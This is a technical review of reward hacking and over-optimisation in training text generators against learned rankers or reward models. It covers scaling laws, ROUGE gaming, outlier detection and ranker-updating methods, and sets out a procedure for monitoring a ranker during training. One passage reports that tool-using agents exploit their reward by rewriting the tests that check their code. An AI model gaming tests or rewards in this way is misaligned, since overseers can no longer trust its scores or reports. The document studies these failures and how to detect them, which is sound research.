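Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They computed each reward's distance from the true reward on three sets of movements (random, expert, and a mixture), then trained new agents on each reward. They also designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) trains a reward and an agent together, somewhat like a GAN.

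| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return of a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, position only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, position and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

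When compared on random or expert movements, Mirage looks as good as the best learned rewards, but an agent trained on it does about as badly as one trained on the worst. The random and expert movements go near the false spot too rarely to affect the distance, but the agent finds it. A ranker may have similar errors on kinds of text that BART almost never writes, and a check on BART's ordinary candidates would miss them.

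The AIRL rows show what can happen when a reward and an agent are trained jointly. The agents trained alongside these rewards did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the finished rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the rewards were reasonable only for the movements of the original agents. JGR's final ranker might likewise be accurate on its own generator's summaries but work poorly for training a fresh copy of BART. That would be a problem for a developer who wanted to reuse the ranker, but not for the original run.

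*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error in the policy's average reward in terms of the reward model's error on its own training data and a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that data. For example, if a habit occurs in 0.1% of the ranker's training candidates and later in 20% of the generator's summaries, the ranker's mistake about that habit has 200 times as much weight in the average reward as it had in training.

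The check therefore has to be repeated on new texts as the generator changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this every 50 training steps, measuring how often the reward model and a second, trusted reward model agree on which of two texts from the current policy is better. JGR could do the same with ROUGE in place of the trusted model.

### A procedure for checking a ranker during training

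1. Before training, set aside about 300 articles that neither model will train on. Have the starting generator write eight candidates for each, with the same sampling settings as in training. Add a few deliberately bad summaries, such as one that repeats a single sentence, to cover texts the generator doesn't write yet. Keep all of these.
2. After every 100 generator updates, have the current generator write eight new candidates for the same articles.
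3. Score every candidate with both the ranker and the metric, and store the two scores side by side.
4. For each article, compute Kendall's $\tau$ and the Pearson distance, and note whether the ranker and the metric agree on the best candidate. Leave out of $\tau$ any pair whose metric scores are nearly equal. Average the results over articles, and never pool the scores first.
5. Record the average ranker score, the average metric score, the spread of ranker scores within an article, and self-BLEU.
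6. If the ranker has trained since the last check, repeat step 4 on the stored candidates.

Each check needs 2,400 summaries, which adds a little under 5% to the generator's sampling at 512 summaries per update. With 300 articles, a 30% agreement rate on the best candidate has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so a change of two or three points between checks may be noise.

| What the checks show | Likely explanation | What to do |
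|---|---|---|
| Ranker average rises, $\tau$ steady | Normal training, or a change in level | Continue |
| Ranker average rises, metric average flat or falling, $\tau$ falls on new candidates | The generator has reached texts that the ranker misjudges | Pause and read the texts with the highest ranker scores |
| $\tau$ falls while self-BLEU rises | The candidates may be too alike to rank | Sample more candidates and ignore more near-ties before judging the ranker |
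| $\tau$ falls on stored candidates after the ranker trains | The ranker is losing what it learned from earlier candidates | Mix some stored candidates into its training |

A Wasserstein distance can still serve as a quick check, since a sudden jump in the raw distance means that the scores have moved, but only comparing scores with the paired measures distinguishes a change of units from a change of order. All of these checks use ROUGE as the standard, so a generator could pass them all by exploiting a fault that the ranker has learned from ROUGE. Detecting this requires a held-out measure that was not used to train either model.

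## How a generator exploits its ranker, and how that shows

A generator exploits its ranker when its scores rise but its summaries don't improve, or get worse. Researchers also call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation when it comes from training too long on an imperfect reward. Ordinary policy-gradient updates are enough to cause this, without any intention to cheat.

### From a scoring error to a habit

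Suppose the ranker's training candidates happened to do well on ROUGE when they ended with a quotation. Exploitation can then develop like this:

1. The ranker has an error. It gives 2 extra points to any summary that ends with a quotation, whether or not the quotation matters.
2. Sampling finds the error. BART ends only one summary in 1,000 this way, but it writes 512 summaries per update, so one turns up about every second update.
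3. The update makes the habit more common. The summary's advantage is positive, so all its tokens become more probable.
4. The summaries leave the range that the ranker trained on. The generator starts ending every summary with a quotation, then with two, then writes little else. The ranker has never trained on such texts, so its errors on them can be much larger.

The third step can be slow at first and then very fast. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a 2026 paper by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, uses the formula for the ideal result of training on a reward $\hat r$ with a penalty for moving away from the starting generator $\pi_0$:

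$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda \hat r(x,y)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the optimisation. If the quotation makes no other difference to the score, training multiplies the odds of the habit by $e^{2\lambda}$.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Summaries that end with a quotation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 75% |

At a strength of 1, the habit is already seven times as common as before training, but someone who reads 100 summaries still has about an even chance of seeing no examples of it. By a strength of 4, most summaries show it.

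The formula assumes that the ranker's error stays at 2 points, but the fourth step usually increases it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data. The score then depends largely on superficial features that used to accompany quality, such as length or a confident tone.

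### Noise, unfamiliar texts and flawed labels

How much harm a ranker's error does depends on where the error comes from. Some errors are noise. For example, two equally good summaries of the QPR article might say that the manager "will shake hands with John Terry" and that he "will shake John Terry's hand". The ranker may score one slightly higher, and training will favour it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the cost. Let a text's score be its true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ that averages zero. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a text with score $s$ is

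$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (s - \mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If average quality is 0 and the noise varies as much as the quality does, a summary with a score of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. The generator gets only half the improvement that the score suggests, but a higher score still means higher expected quality, so this kind of noise doesn't make the summaries worse.

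The risk is greater when the generator writes texts unlike the ranker's training candidates. Suppose the ranker learned to reward length from candidates of 30 to 90 tokens. The generator might then write a 200-token summary that adds Terry's career record and another player's injury. The ranker would score this summary even higher, but a reader would prefer the shorter one. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as an example. They had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

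Length can also be a misleading signal at lengths covered by the training data. Longer summaries may be better on average only because informative summaries tend to be longer, in which case padding a summary raises its score without adding information. Gao and colleagues expect such errors to behave much like noise in their experiments.

Finally, the ranker can accurately predict labels that are wrong. ROUGE-1 gave a perfect score to the summary that wrongly made Chelsea the hosts. A ranker that learns to predict ROUGE exactly won't penalise this mistake, so making the ranker more accurate wouldn't help. The generator can then learn to include the right names and dates without correctly stating who did what.

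| Source of the error | Quality as the ranker's score rises | Ranker's agreement with ROUGE on new candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Rises, but less than the score suggests | Imperfect but fairly steady |
| Texts unlike the training candidates | Rises, then may fall | Falls |
| Fault in ROUGE | May fall even while ROUGE rises | Can stay high |

Gao and colleagues also mention that a model could deliberately manipulate its scorer, but they thought their models were too weak to do so. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, one way that agents with tools exploit their reward is by rewriting the tests that check their code. A summariser that can only output a summary cannot alter its ranker in this way.

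### Over-optimisation curves

Finding out when quality starts to fall requires measuring it throughout training, which would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of the humans. They treated its score as the true reward and labelled the higher-scoring response in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model while tracking the large reward model's score.

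They compared two ways of optimising. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. For both, they measured the distance from the starting model by KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new model favours texts that the old one rarely wrote. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the true reward followed these curves:

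$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gain disappears. The peak, where the derivative is zero, is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

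The table shows a made-up reinforcement learning run with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Its learned reward grows as $0.6d$, to match Gao and colleagues' finding that the learned reward eventually rises roughly linearly with $d$.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.69 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 4.80 | 0.67 |
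| 148 | 12.2 | 7.31 | 0.00 |

The true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 20, when the learned reward has reached little more than a third of its final value. By 64, the learned reward has risen by almost another 80%, but the texts are worse than they were at 4. At 148, they are no better than before training. The learned reward rises steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only that would think the texts were still improving.

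Good evidence supports the best-of-$n$ formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the initial slopes of the learned and true rewards mostly to noise, and the later fall in the true reward mostly to texts outside the training range. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality fell more slowly.

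But the experiment can't show the effect of flawed labels, because the same large model both supplied the labels and measured the true reward. For JGR, this would be like assuming that ROUGE is always right.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. It found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted results from methods like DPO well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

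### Tests with newer models

Aouad and colleagues repeated the simulated design with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained learned rewards of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest true reward each could reach. Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

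Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, and only slowly. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the limit by about 10%.

The measured peaks followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest learned reward, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. A straight line explained only 57.1%. The experiment used best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of stored responses, so it doesn't show what happens when a generator is trained.

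Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained generators on creative writing. Learned judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose between pairs of new stories from the generator. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes stood in for true quality. Raychev and colleagues converted this larger judge's choices into Elo ratings, which predict how often one version of a generator would beat another.

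In one run, a four-billion-parameter generator was trained with a judge of the same size that reasoned before each verdict. The generator's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one. Another generator, trained with a version of the judge that had not yet had its specialised training, peaked lower but finished higher, at 542.

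Generators trained with judges that gave a verdict without reasoning fell less, losing an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges. Some runs reached their highest rating at the last recorded step, so it is unknown whether they would have declined with longer training.

Larger generators peaked sooner with a reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter generator peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Both findings could be right, because a larger generator may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps, although the larger model in Gao and colleagues' runs diverged less. Both studies tested few model sizes.

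A judge's accuracy on fixed examples didn't predict how well it would hold up when used to train a generator. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the generators trained on their rewards reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Training a judge for longer raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3% but made it a worse source of rewards.

It is unclear whether people would agree with these ratings. The 32-billion-parameter judge was trained on human-written stories and belongs to the same model family as the judges it evaluates. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger judge to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run, it chose the story from the run with a non-reasoning judge 42 times, close to an even split. The recent results are therefore better evidence that simulated quality rises and then falls than for any particular ranking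 of judges.

### Gaming ROUGE itself

A fixed formula has no training range to leave, but a generator can still raise its score without writing better. Take the reference "queens park rangers host chelsea on sunday" again:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| chelsea sunday queens park rangers host on | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| qpr play chelsea at loftus road this sunday | 0.29 | 0.29 |

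The jumbled candidate scores much higher on both measures. When ROUGE is the only training reward, readability increases the reward only if it helps the sentence match the reference.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, saw this in practice. They trained a recurrent network on CNN/DailyMail by likelihood, by reinforcement learning on ROUGE, and by a mixture of the two:

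$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}$ is the likelihood loss and $\gamma$ controls the balance.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 |

The model trained only on the ROUGE reward had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores. But when five people rated each of 100 examples, its summaries scored lowest for readability, and those from the mixture scored highest.

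*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) attributes the poor readability to the model losing what it had learned about language from likelihood training. It also reports that training on a learned combination of metrics, which gave ROUGE-L less weight, significantly improved how relevant people found the summaries.

JGR keeps the likelihood loss throughout training, as Paulus and colleagues' mixed loss does, which should help keep its output fluent. But the generator can still learn from the ranker's scores to produce text that ROUGE wrongly rewards.

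### Signs during training, and false alarms

Developers usually notice exploitation from changes in the scores or the texts. Each of these changes can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Harmless cause | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker's score rises while a held-out measure falls | The held-out measure is noisy or penalises a harmless change of style | Use several held-out measures and read the texts |
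| Ranker's score jumps suddenly | The ranker has just retrained and its scores have shifted | Rescore stored candidates |
| Candidates become more alike | The generator has settled on a good answer | See whether held-out quality rises too |
| Summaries grow longer | Earlier summaries left out important facts | Compare summaries of equal length |
| Stock phrases spread | The phrases are normal for this kind of text | Delete the phrase and score the text again |
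| Texts become outliers in the ranker's internal representation | The generator has learned to write better than it did at the start | Have people read the outliers |

The most useful sign of exploitation is that the reward rises while held-out measures fall, because this checks the reward against measures the generator isn't trained on. The check depends on the held-out measures having different faults from the ranker. A second ranker trained on the same ROUGE labels could overrate the same summaries, so its scores might not fall.

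In JGR, the ranker's scores can jump when the ranker retrains. A jump in the middle of a generator block must come from a change in the summaries, because the ranker is fixed during that block. The change could be a real improvement or an exploit of the ranker.

In Shen and colleagues' run with a frozen ranker, the clearest warning was falling diversity, shown by a rapid rise in self-BLEU. Outputs can lack diversity even when they are rated highly. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories at the highest-rated point opened with the same line. The judge compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalise repetition across the whole collection. JGR's ranker had the same limitation on PersonaChat.

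Deleting a repeated phrase and scoring the text again tests whether the phrase raises the reward. If a summary scores 1.4 with "in a dramatic twist" and 0.2 without it, the phrase accounts for 1.2 points even though it adds no facts. If the score hardly changes, the generator may have picked up the phrase for another reason, such as that it was common in the human summaries.

Length is easy to measure, but a generator whose summaries stay at 60 tokens can still be exploiting some other feature that the ranker rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a penalty on length didn't remove over-optimisation and might even have made it worse. It also found that smaller models relied more heavily on length.

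### Outliers inside the reward model

Checks for length or stock phrases only find problems that someone has thought to look for. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look instead for responses that the reward model represents unusually. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each response into a short list of numbers called a latent representation, then computes the reward from that. Training seeks a representation $Z$ that maximises

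$$I(Z;Y) - \eta\, I(Z;X),$$

where $X$ is the text and $Y$ records which response people preferred. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\eta$ controls how strongly training compresses the text. The aim is to keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest, such as incidental features of style.

To set a standard for normal responses, Miao and colleagues take responses from the generator before reinforcement learning and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their representations. They then measure how far a new response's representation $z$ lies from the mean by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

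$$D^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

This distance treats a deviation as larger in directions where normal responses vary little. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A response that differs from the mean by 4 on the first number has a squared distance of $4^2/4 = 4$. One that differs by only 2 on the second has a squared distance of $2^2/0.25 = 16$ and is much more unusual.

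If normal representations follow a Gaussian distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, from which we can compute the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed. In the example, the probabilities are 14% and 0.03%. Miao and colleagues flag a response if its probability is below a threshold such as 1%. They measure how severe the exploitation is by the share of responses flagged, which they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

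The InfoRM paper reports that, across four language models and 15 datasets, exploitative responses consistently appeared as outliers, while normal responses stayed close to the original ones. Generators trained on InfoRM also won more comparisons against the starting model than those trained on a standard reward model. Penalizing distance from the original responses improved the results further.

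GPT-4 identified the exploitative responses and judged the comparisons, so the results depend on its judgment. If it missed some kind of exploitation, the results would not include it.

A 1% threshold would flag about 24 of 2,400 ordinary summaries by chance, and more if their representations don't follow a normal distribution. A rise in the share flagged from 1% to 10% is therefore a much better reason to investigate than any single outlier. But even a large rise shows only that the new texts differ from the old ones, which a developer would also expect if training had greatly improved them.

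Flawed labels may produce no outliers. For example, if a reward model doesn't distinguish the home team from the away team, a summary that reverses them can fall well within the normal range. JGR's ranker also lacks InfoRM's compression step, so its internal representation may separate exploitative summaries less clearly.

### JGR's results outside ROUGE

Shen and colleagues recognised that a generator trained by reinforcement learning might earn a higher reward while getting worse in other ways, so they tested JGR on CNN/DailyMail with three automatic measures that were not used in its training. BERTScore uses a pre-trained language model to compare the meaning of a summary with that of the reference. FactCC and QuestEval use trained models to check whether a summary is consistent with the article. A higher score is better on all three.

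| Output | BERTScore | FactCC | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 88.47 | 57.54 | 50.56 |
| JGR generator | 88.90 | 60.33 | 52.09 |
| JGR ranker's pick | 88.96 | 61.59 | 52.18 |

None of the three measures fell, so there is no sign of quality falling as reward rose, which would happen under severe exploitation. BERTScore is the least independent of the three because it uses the same human references as ROUGE. The two consistency measures are more informative, but copying sentences from the article could raise them without improving the summary. They are also learned models, with errors of their own.

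Shen and colleagues then had people compare summaries from the JGR generator and BART on 100 randomly chosen test articles. Three annotators judged each pair independently, with the two summaries in random order. A system won if at least two annotators preferred its summary; otherwise the pair counted as a tie. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for JGR's share of wins, excluding ties, calculated from the counts.

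| Quality | JGR wins | Ties | BART wins | JGR's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 58 | 3 | 39 | 50–69% |
| Factual consistency | 61 | 7 | 32 | 55–74% |
| Readability | 45 | 15 | 40 | 42–63% |

The result for factual consistency is fairly strong. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 61 to 32 would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. It is also the most reassuring result, because ROUGE measures factual consistency poorly. For informativeness, the corresponding probability is about 7%, so the lead may well be real, but the evidence is weaker.

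Shen and colleagues conclude that JGR's summaries are as readable as BART's. The counts are consistent with that, but also with JGR winning only 42% of comparisons, which would be a noticeable loss of readability. If JGR's true share were 53%, close to the observed share, a study would need about 2,200 decided comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%.

A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out rare faults. A fault that affects 1% of summaries has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. Even if it appears, a comparison of which summary is better may not record it. The evaluation can therefore rule out a collapse like the one Paulus and colleagues saw with ROUGE-only training, but not an exploit in its early stages.

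## Whether updating the ranker prevents exploitation

A frozen ranker keeps making the same mistakes however often the generator exploits them. Retraining it on the generator's latest texts can correct those mistakes, but only if the new texts are labeled correctly. In experiments that compare the two, an updated ranker usually resists exploitation for longer than a frozen one, but updating can also introduce new problems.

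### How a fresh label corrects an error

Take again the ranker that gives 2 extra points to any summary ending with a quotation. Write its score as $s = u + wq$, where $q$ is 1 for a summary that ends with a quotation and 0 otherwise, $w$ is the bonus, and $u$ covers everything else. Under JGR's softmax loss, the gradient for the bonus is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \sum_k p_k q_k - q^+,$$

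where $p_k$ is the probability the ranker gives candidate $k$ of being the best, and $q^+$ is the value of $q$ for the positive. A positive gradient means that training lowers the bonus.

Suppose that one of three otherwise equal candidate summaries ends with a quotation, and the ranker adds a bonus of 2 to its score for this. The ranker then gives it a probability of 0.79. When ROUGE labels it a negative, the gradient is 0.79 and the bonus falls. When ROUGE labels it the positive, the gradient is −0.21 and the bonus rises by much less. If quotations make no difference to ROUGE, the summary is the positive a third of the time, so the average gradient is 0.45 and the bonus shrinks. It stops shrinking at zero, where the ranker gives each candidate a probability of one third.

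Updating the ranker can correct a habit of the generator only if the ranker trains on examples of that habit. In a ranker block on CNN/DailyMail, the generator writes 1,024 summaries per update, and the ranker trains on only 3 of every 16. If one summary in 1,000 ends with a quotation, the ranker trains on such a summary about once every five updates. If the habit spreads to 5% of summaries, the ranker trains on about ten per update. The evidence against a habit therefore grows as the habit spreads, which is the main reason to expect updating to work.

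Retraining moves the ranker towards agreement with the labels, so the labels also have to be right. If ROUGE scores the summary with the quotation higher 60% of the time instead of a third of the time, the bonus in the same calculation settles at 1.10.

### Cooper

Mathematics offers nearly ideal labels, because a program can compare an answer with the answer key. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, used such a program to keep a reward model up to date. Their reward model reads a question, the correct answer and a solution, and scores whether the solution is right. Each training step goes as follows:

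1. The generator writes 16 solutions to each question.
2. The reward model scores them, and a GRPO update changes the generator.
3. A rule-based program, Math-Verify, finds solutions whose final answer matches the key. One of these, chosen at random, becomes the positive.
4. A language model rewrites the positive so that it ends in a wrong answer, and tries again if Math-Verify still accepts the result. The rewritten solution becomes the negative.
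5. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Math-Verify is a strict rule that often rejects right answers in unexpected formats. In a test on 1,098 solutions, it accepted 360, of which 345 were right, a precision of 96%. But 549 of the solutions were right, so its recall was only 63%. Cooper uses the rule mainly to confirm that positives are right, which it does well. The negatives are a little less reliable. Math-Verify rejected 738 solutions in the test, and 204 of those were right. A rejection alone is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong, so the negative label depends on the rewriting model having changed the answer.

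Hong and colleagues trained two small language models on 10,000 questions and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, printed average | Qwen2.5-1.5B, recalculated | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.93 | 54.57 | 38.50 |
| Rule alone | 57.48 | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| Frozen reward model | 38.91 | 29.17 | 24.80 |
| Cooper | 58.02 | 58.02 | 42.69 |

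Hong and colleagues print an average of 38.91 for the frozen model on Qwen, but its five benchmark scores average 29.17, so the printed average is wrong if those scores are right. They also call the fall from 54.93 to 38.91 a 16% relative decrease, but it is 16 percentage points, or 29% of the starting score. Recalculating the averages from the benchmark scores gives a fall of about 25 points. The error therefore understates the damage and doesn't weaken their conclusion.

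With the frozen reward model, the reward jumped towards its maximum of 1.0 around step 120, while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%, and then to 29.70% by the final test. With Cooper, which updates the reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and MATH500 accuracy ended at 58.05%. The frozen run had reached about the same accuracy before it collapsed, so a developer who stopped it in time might have lost little on that benchmark. Updating let training continue without a collapse, but it didn't clearly raise the best accuracy.

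Cooper's lead over the rule alone is also small, at 0.54 points on Qwen and 0.50 on Llama. Cooper needs the rule for training, so anyone who can use Cooper could instead use the rule directly, without a reward model. The comparison with the frozen model is the strong result.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout Cooper's training, compared with 89.42% for the frozen version. The two versions were almost equally accurate on the benchmark but produced very different generators, so they must have scored texts outside the benchmark differently.

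It is less clear how Cooper's updates produced this difference. Solutions that the reward model wrongly scores highly are never used as negatives, because every negative is a correct solution rewritten to be wrong. The updates may work because the two solutions in each pair share a style. If a confident tone earns extra points, it probably appears in both, so the reward model learns to tell them apart by the final answer. This explanation is conjecture, and it wouldn't cover an exploit that never appears in a correct solution, such as a reply with no answer at all.

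### Discriminators that follow the generator

Open-ended chat has no answer key, but a stronger model's replies can be used instead. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its text outputs. Its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a discriminator to score GPT-5-Chat's reply above the student's for the same prompt. The score the discriminator gives the student's reply is the student's reward. Training updates both the discriminator and the student on every batch.

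Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on the output of a fixed student, froze the discriminator, and then trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's replies on the test prompts averaged 329. When the discriminator was trained alongside the student, no such collapse occurred over a much longer run.

A formula from a later paper explains why a discriminator should correct itself. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal discriminator's score is

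$$r^*(x,y) = \log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that the teacher writes reply $y$, $q$ is the probability of that reply among the discriminator's negatives, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Suppose the teacher ends 5% of its replies with a recap and the student does so in 1%. If nothing else differs, a reply with a recap scores 1.65 higher than one without. A frozen discriminator keeps paying that bonus even when every reply has a recap. An updated one pays nothing once the student reaches 5%, and at 20% it takes off 1.56 points.

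This correction pulls the student back towards the teacher's habits, good or bad. It suits GAD because the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, was much stronger than the students. On a test scored by GPT-4o, GAD raised a seven-billion-parameter student's score from 48.7 to 50.8, while ordinary supervised training on the teacher's replies raised it to 49.2. Human judges also preferred GAD's replies in most comparisons.

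GAD's co-trained discriminator prevented a collapse, but it didn't entirely remove the pressure towards long replies, which the frozen discriminator had rewarded. The 14-billion-parameter student's replies on the main test set grew from 322 tokens to 439, a third longer than the teacher's. Ye and colleagues also chose which saved version to report partly by requiring an acceptable reply length.

The student and the discriminator also have to start at a similar level. Without initial discriminator training, the seven-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below ordinary supervised training. Using a discriminator twice the student's size lowered the score from 50.8 to 50.5. JGR trains its ranker at length before the generator uses any ranker rewards, which serves a similar purpose.

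### A frozen verifier that was wrong from the start

*RL Tango* (2025) describes a verifier that judges each step of a mathematical solution. The verifier is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correctly predicting whether the final answer matches the answer key. The generator is updated three times for each verifier update. A seven-billion-parameter generator trained with GRPO on answer checks alone averaged 37.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.1% when the co-trained verifier's rewards were added.

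In a smaller test, models had to join the last letters of a list of words. A generator trained with a frozen verifier made no progress for the first 20 steps and finished below one trained without any verifier. The frozen verifier's judgments were inaccurate from the start, so they misdirected training before the generator had time to exploit anything. The cause was therefore different from that of Cooper's similar result. The generator began to improve as the training schedule shifted weight from the verifier's judgments to the answer key.

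The same schedule applies when the verifier is updated. With GRPO, the verifier's share of the advantage starts at 10% and decays to 0.1%, partly to reduce the risk of exploitation late in training. *RL Tango* is good evidence that a generator can learn more from an updated verifier than from an answer key, but because of this schedule it is weaker evidence that updating alone prevents exploitation.

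### Retraining in rounds

Developers who use human preferences can't collect new labels after every step, so they usually retrain the reward model in rounds, each with new comparisons of the current generator's responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model supplied the labels and the measure of true quality. The generator had 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

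Retraining the ranker helped a great deal. In the first round, the true quality score fell below zero once the generator had moved more than about 200 units of KL divergence from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance, however Wolf and colleagues reused the data. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant they tried.

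Their choices about old data and old generators are relevant to JGR:

| Choice | What Wolf and colleagues found | What JGR does |
|---|---|---|
| Train the scorer on all rounds' data | Best results | – |
| Train it on a sample from all rounds, with the total held constant | Slightly better than the latest data alone | – |
| Train it on the latest data alone | Much better than a single round | Yes |
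| Restart the generator from its original version each round | Most robust | – |
| Continue from the latest generator | Often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation | Yes |

Much of the benefit of keeping all the data may come from having more of it. By the fourth round, the full set was four times as large as the latest batch. When Wolf and colleagues held the total number of examples constant, keeping old ones helped only slightly.

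The generators that continued from the previous round had trouble because their output had become less varied, which left later training with little variety to learn from. JGR also continues from its latest generator, but it retrains the ranker after every 500 generator steps instead of every 6,000. That should catch an exploit earlier, although no experiment has compared the two intervals in JGR. If a run has already collapsed, it makes sense to go back to an earlier version of the generator as well as retrain the ranker.

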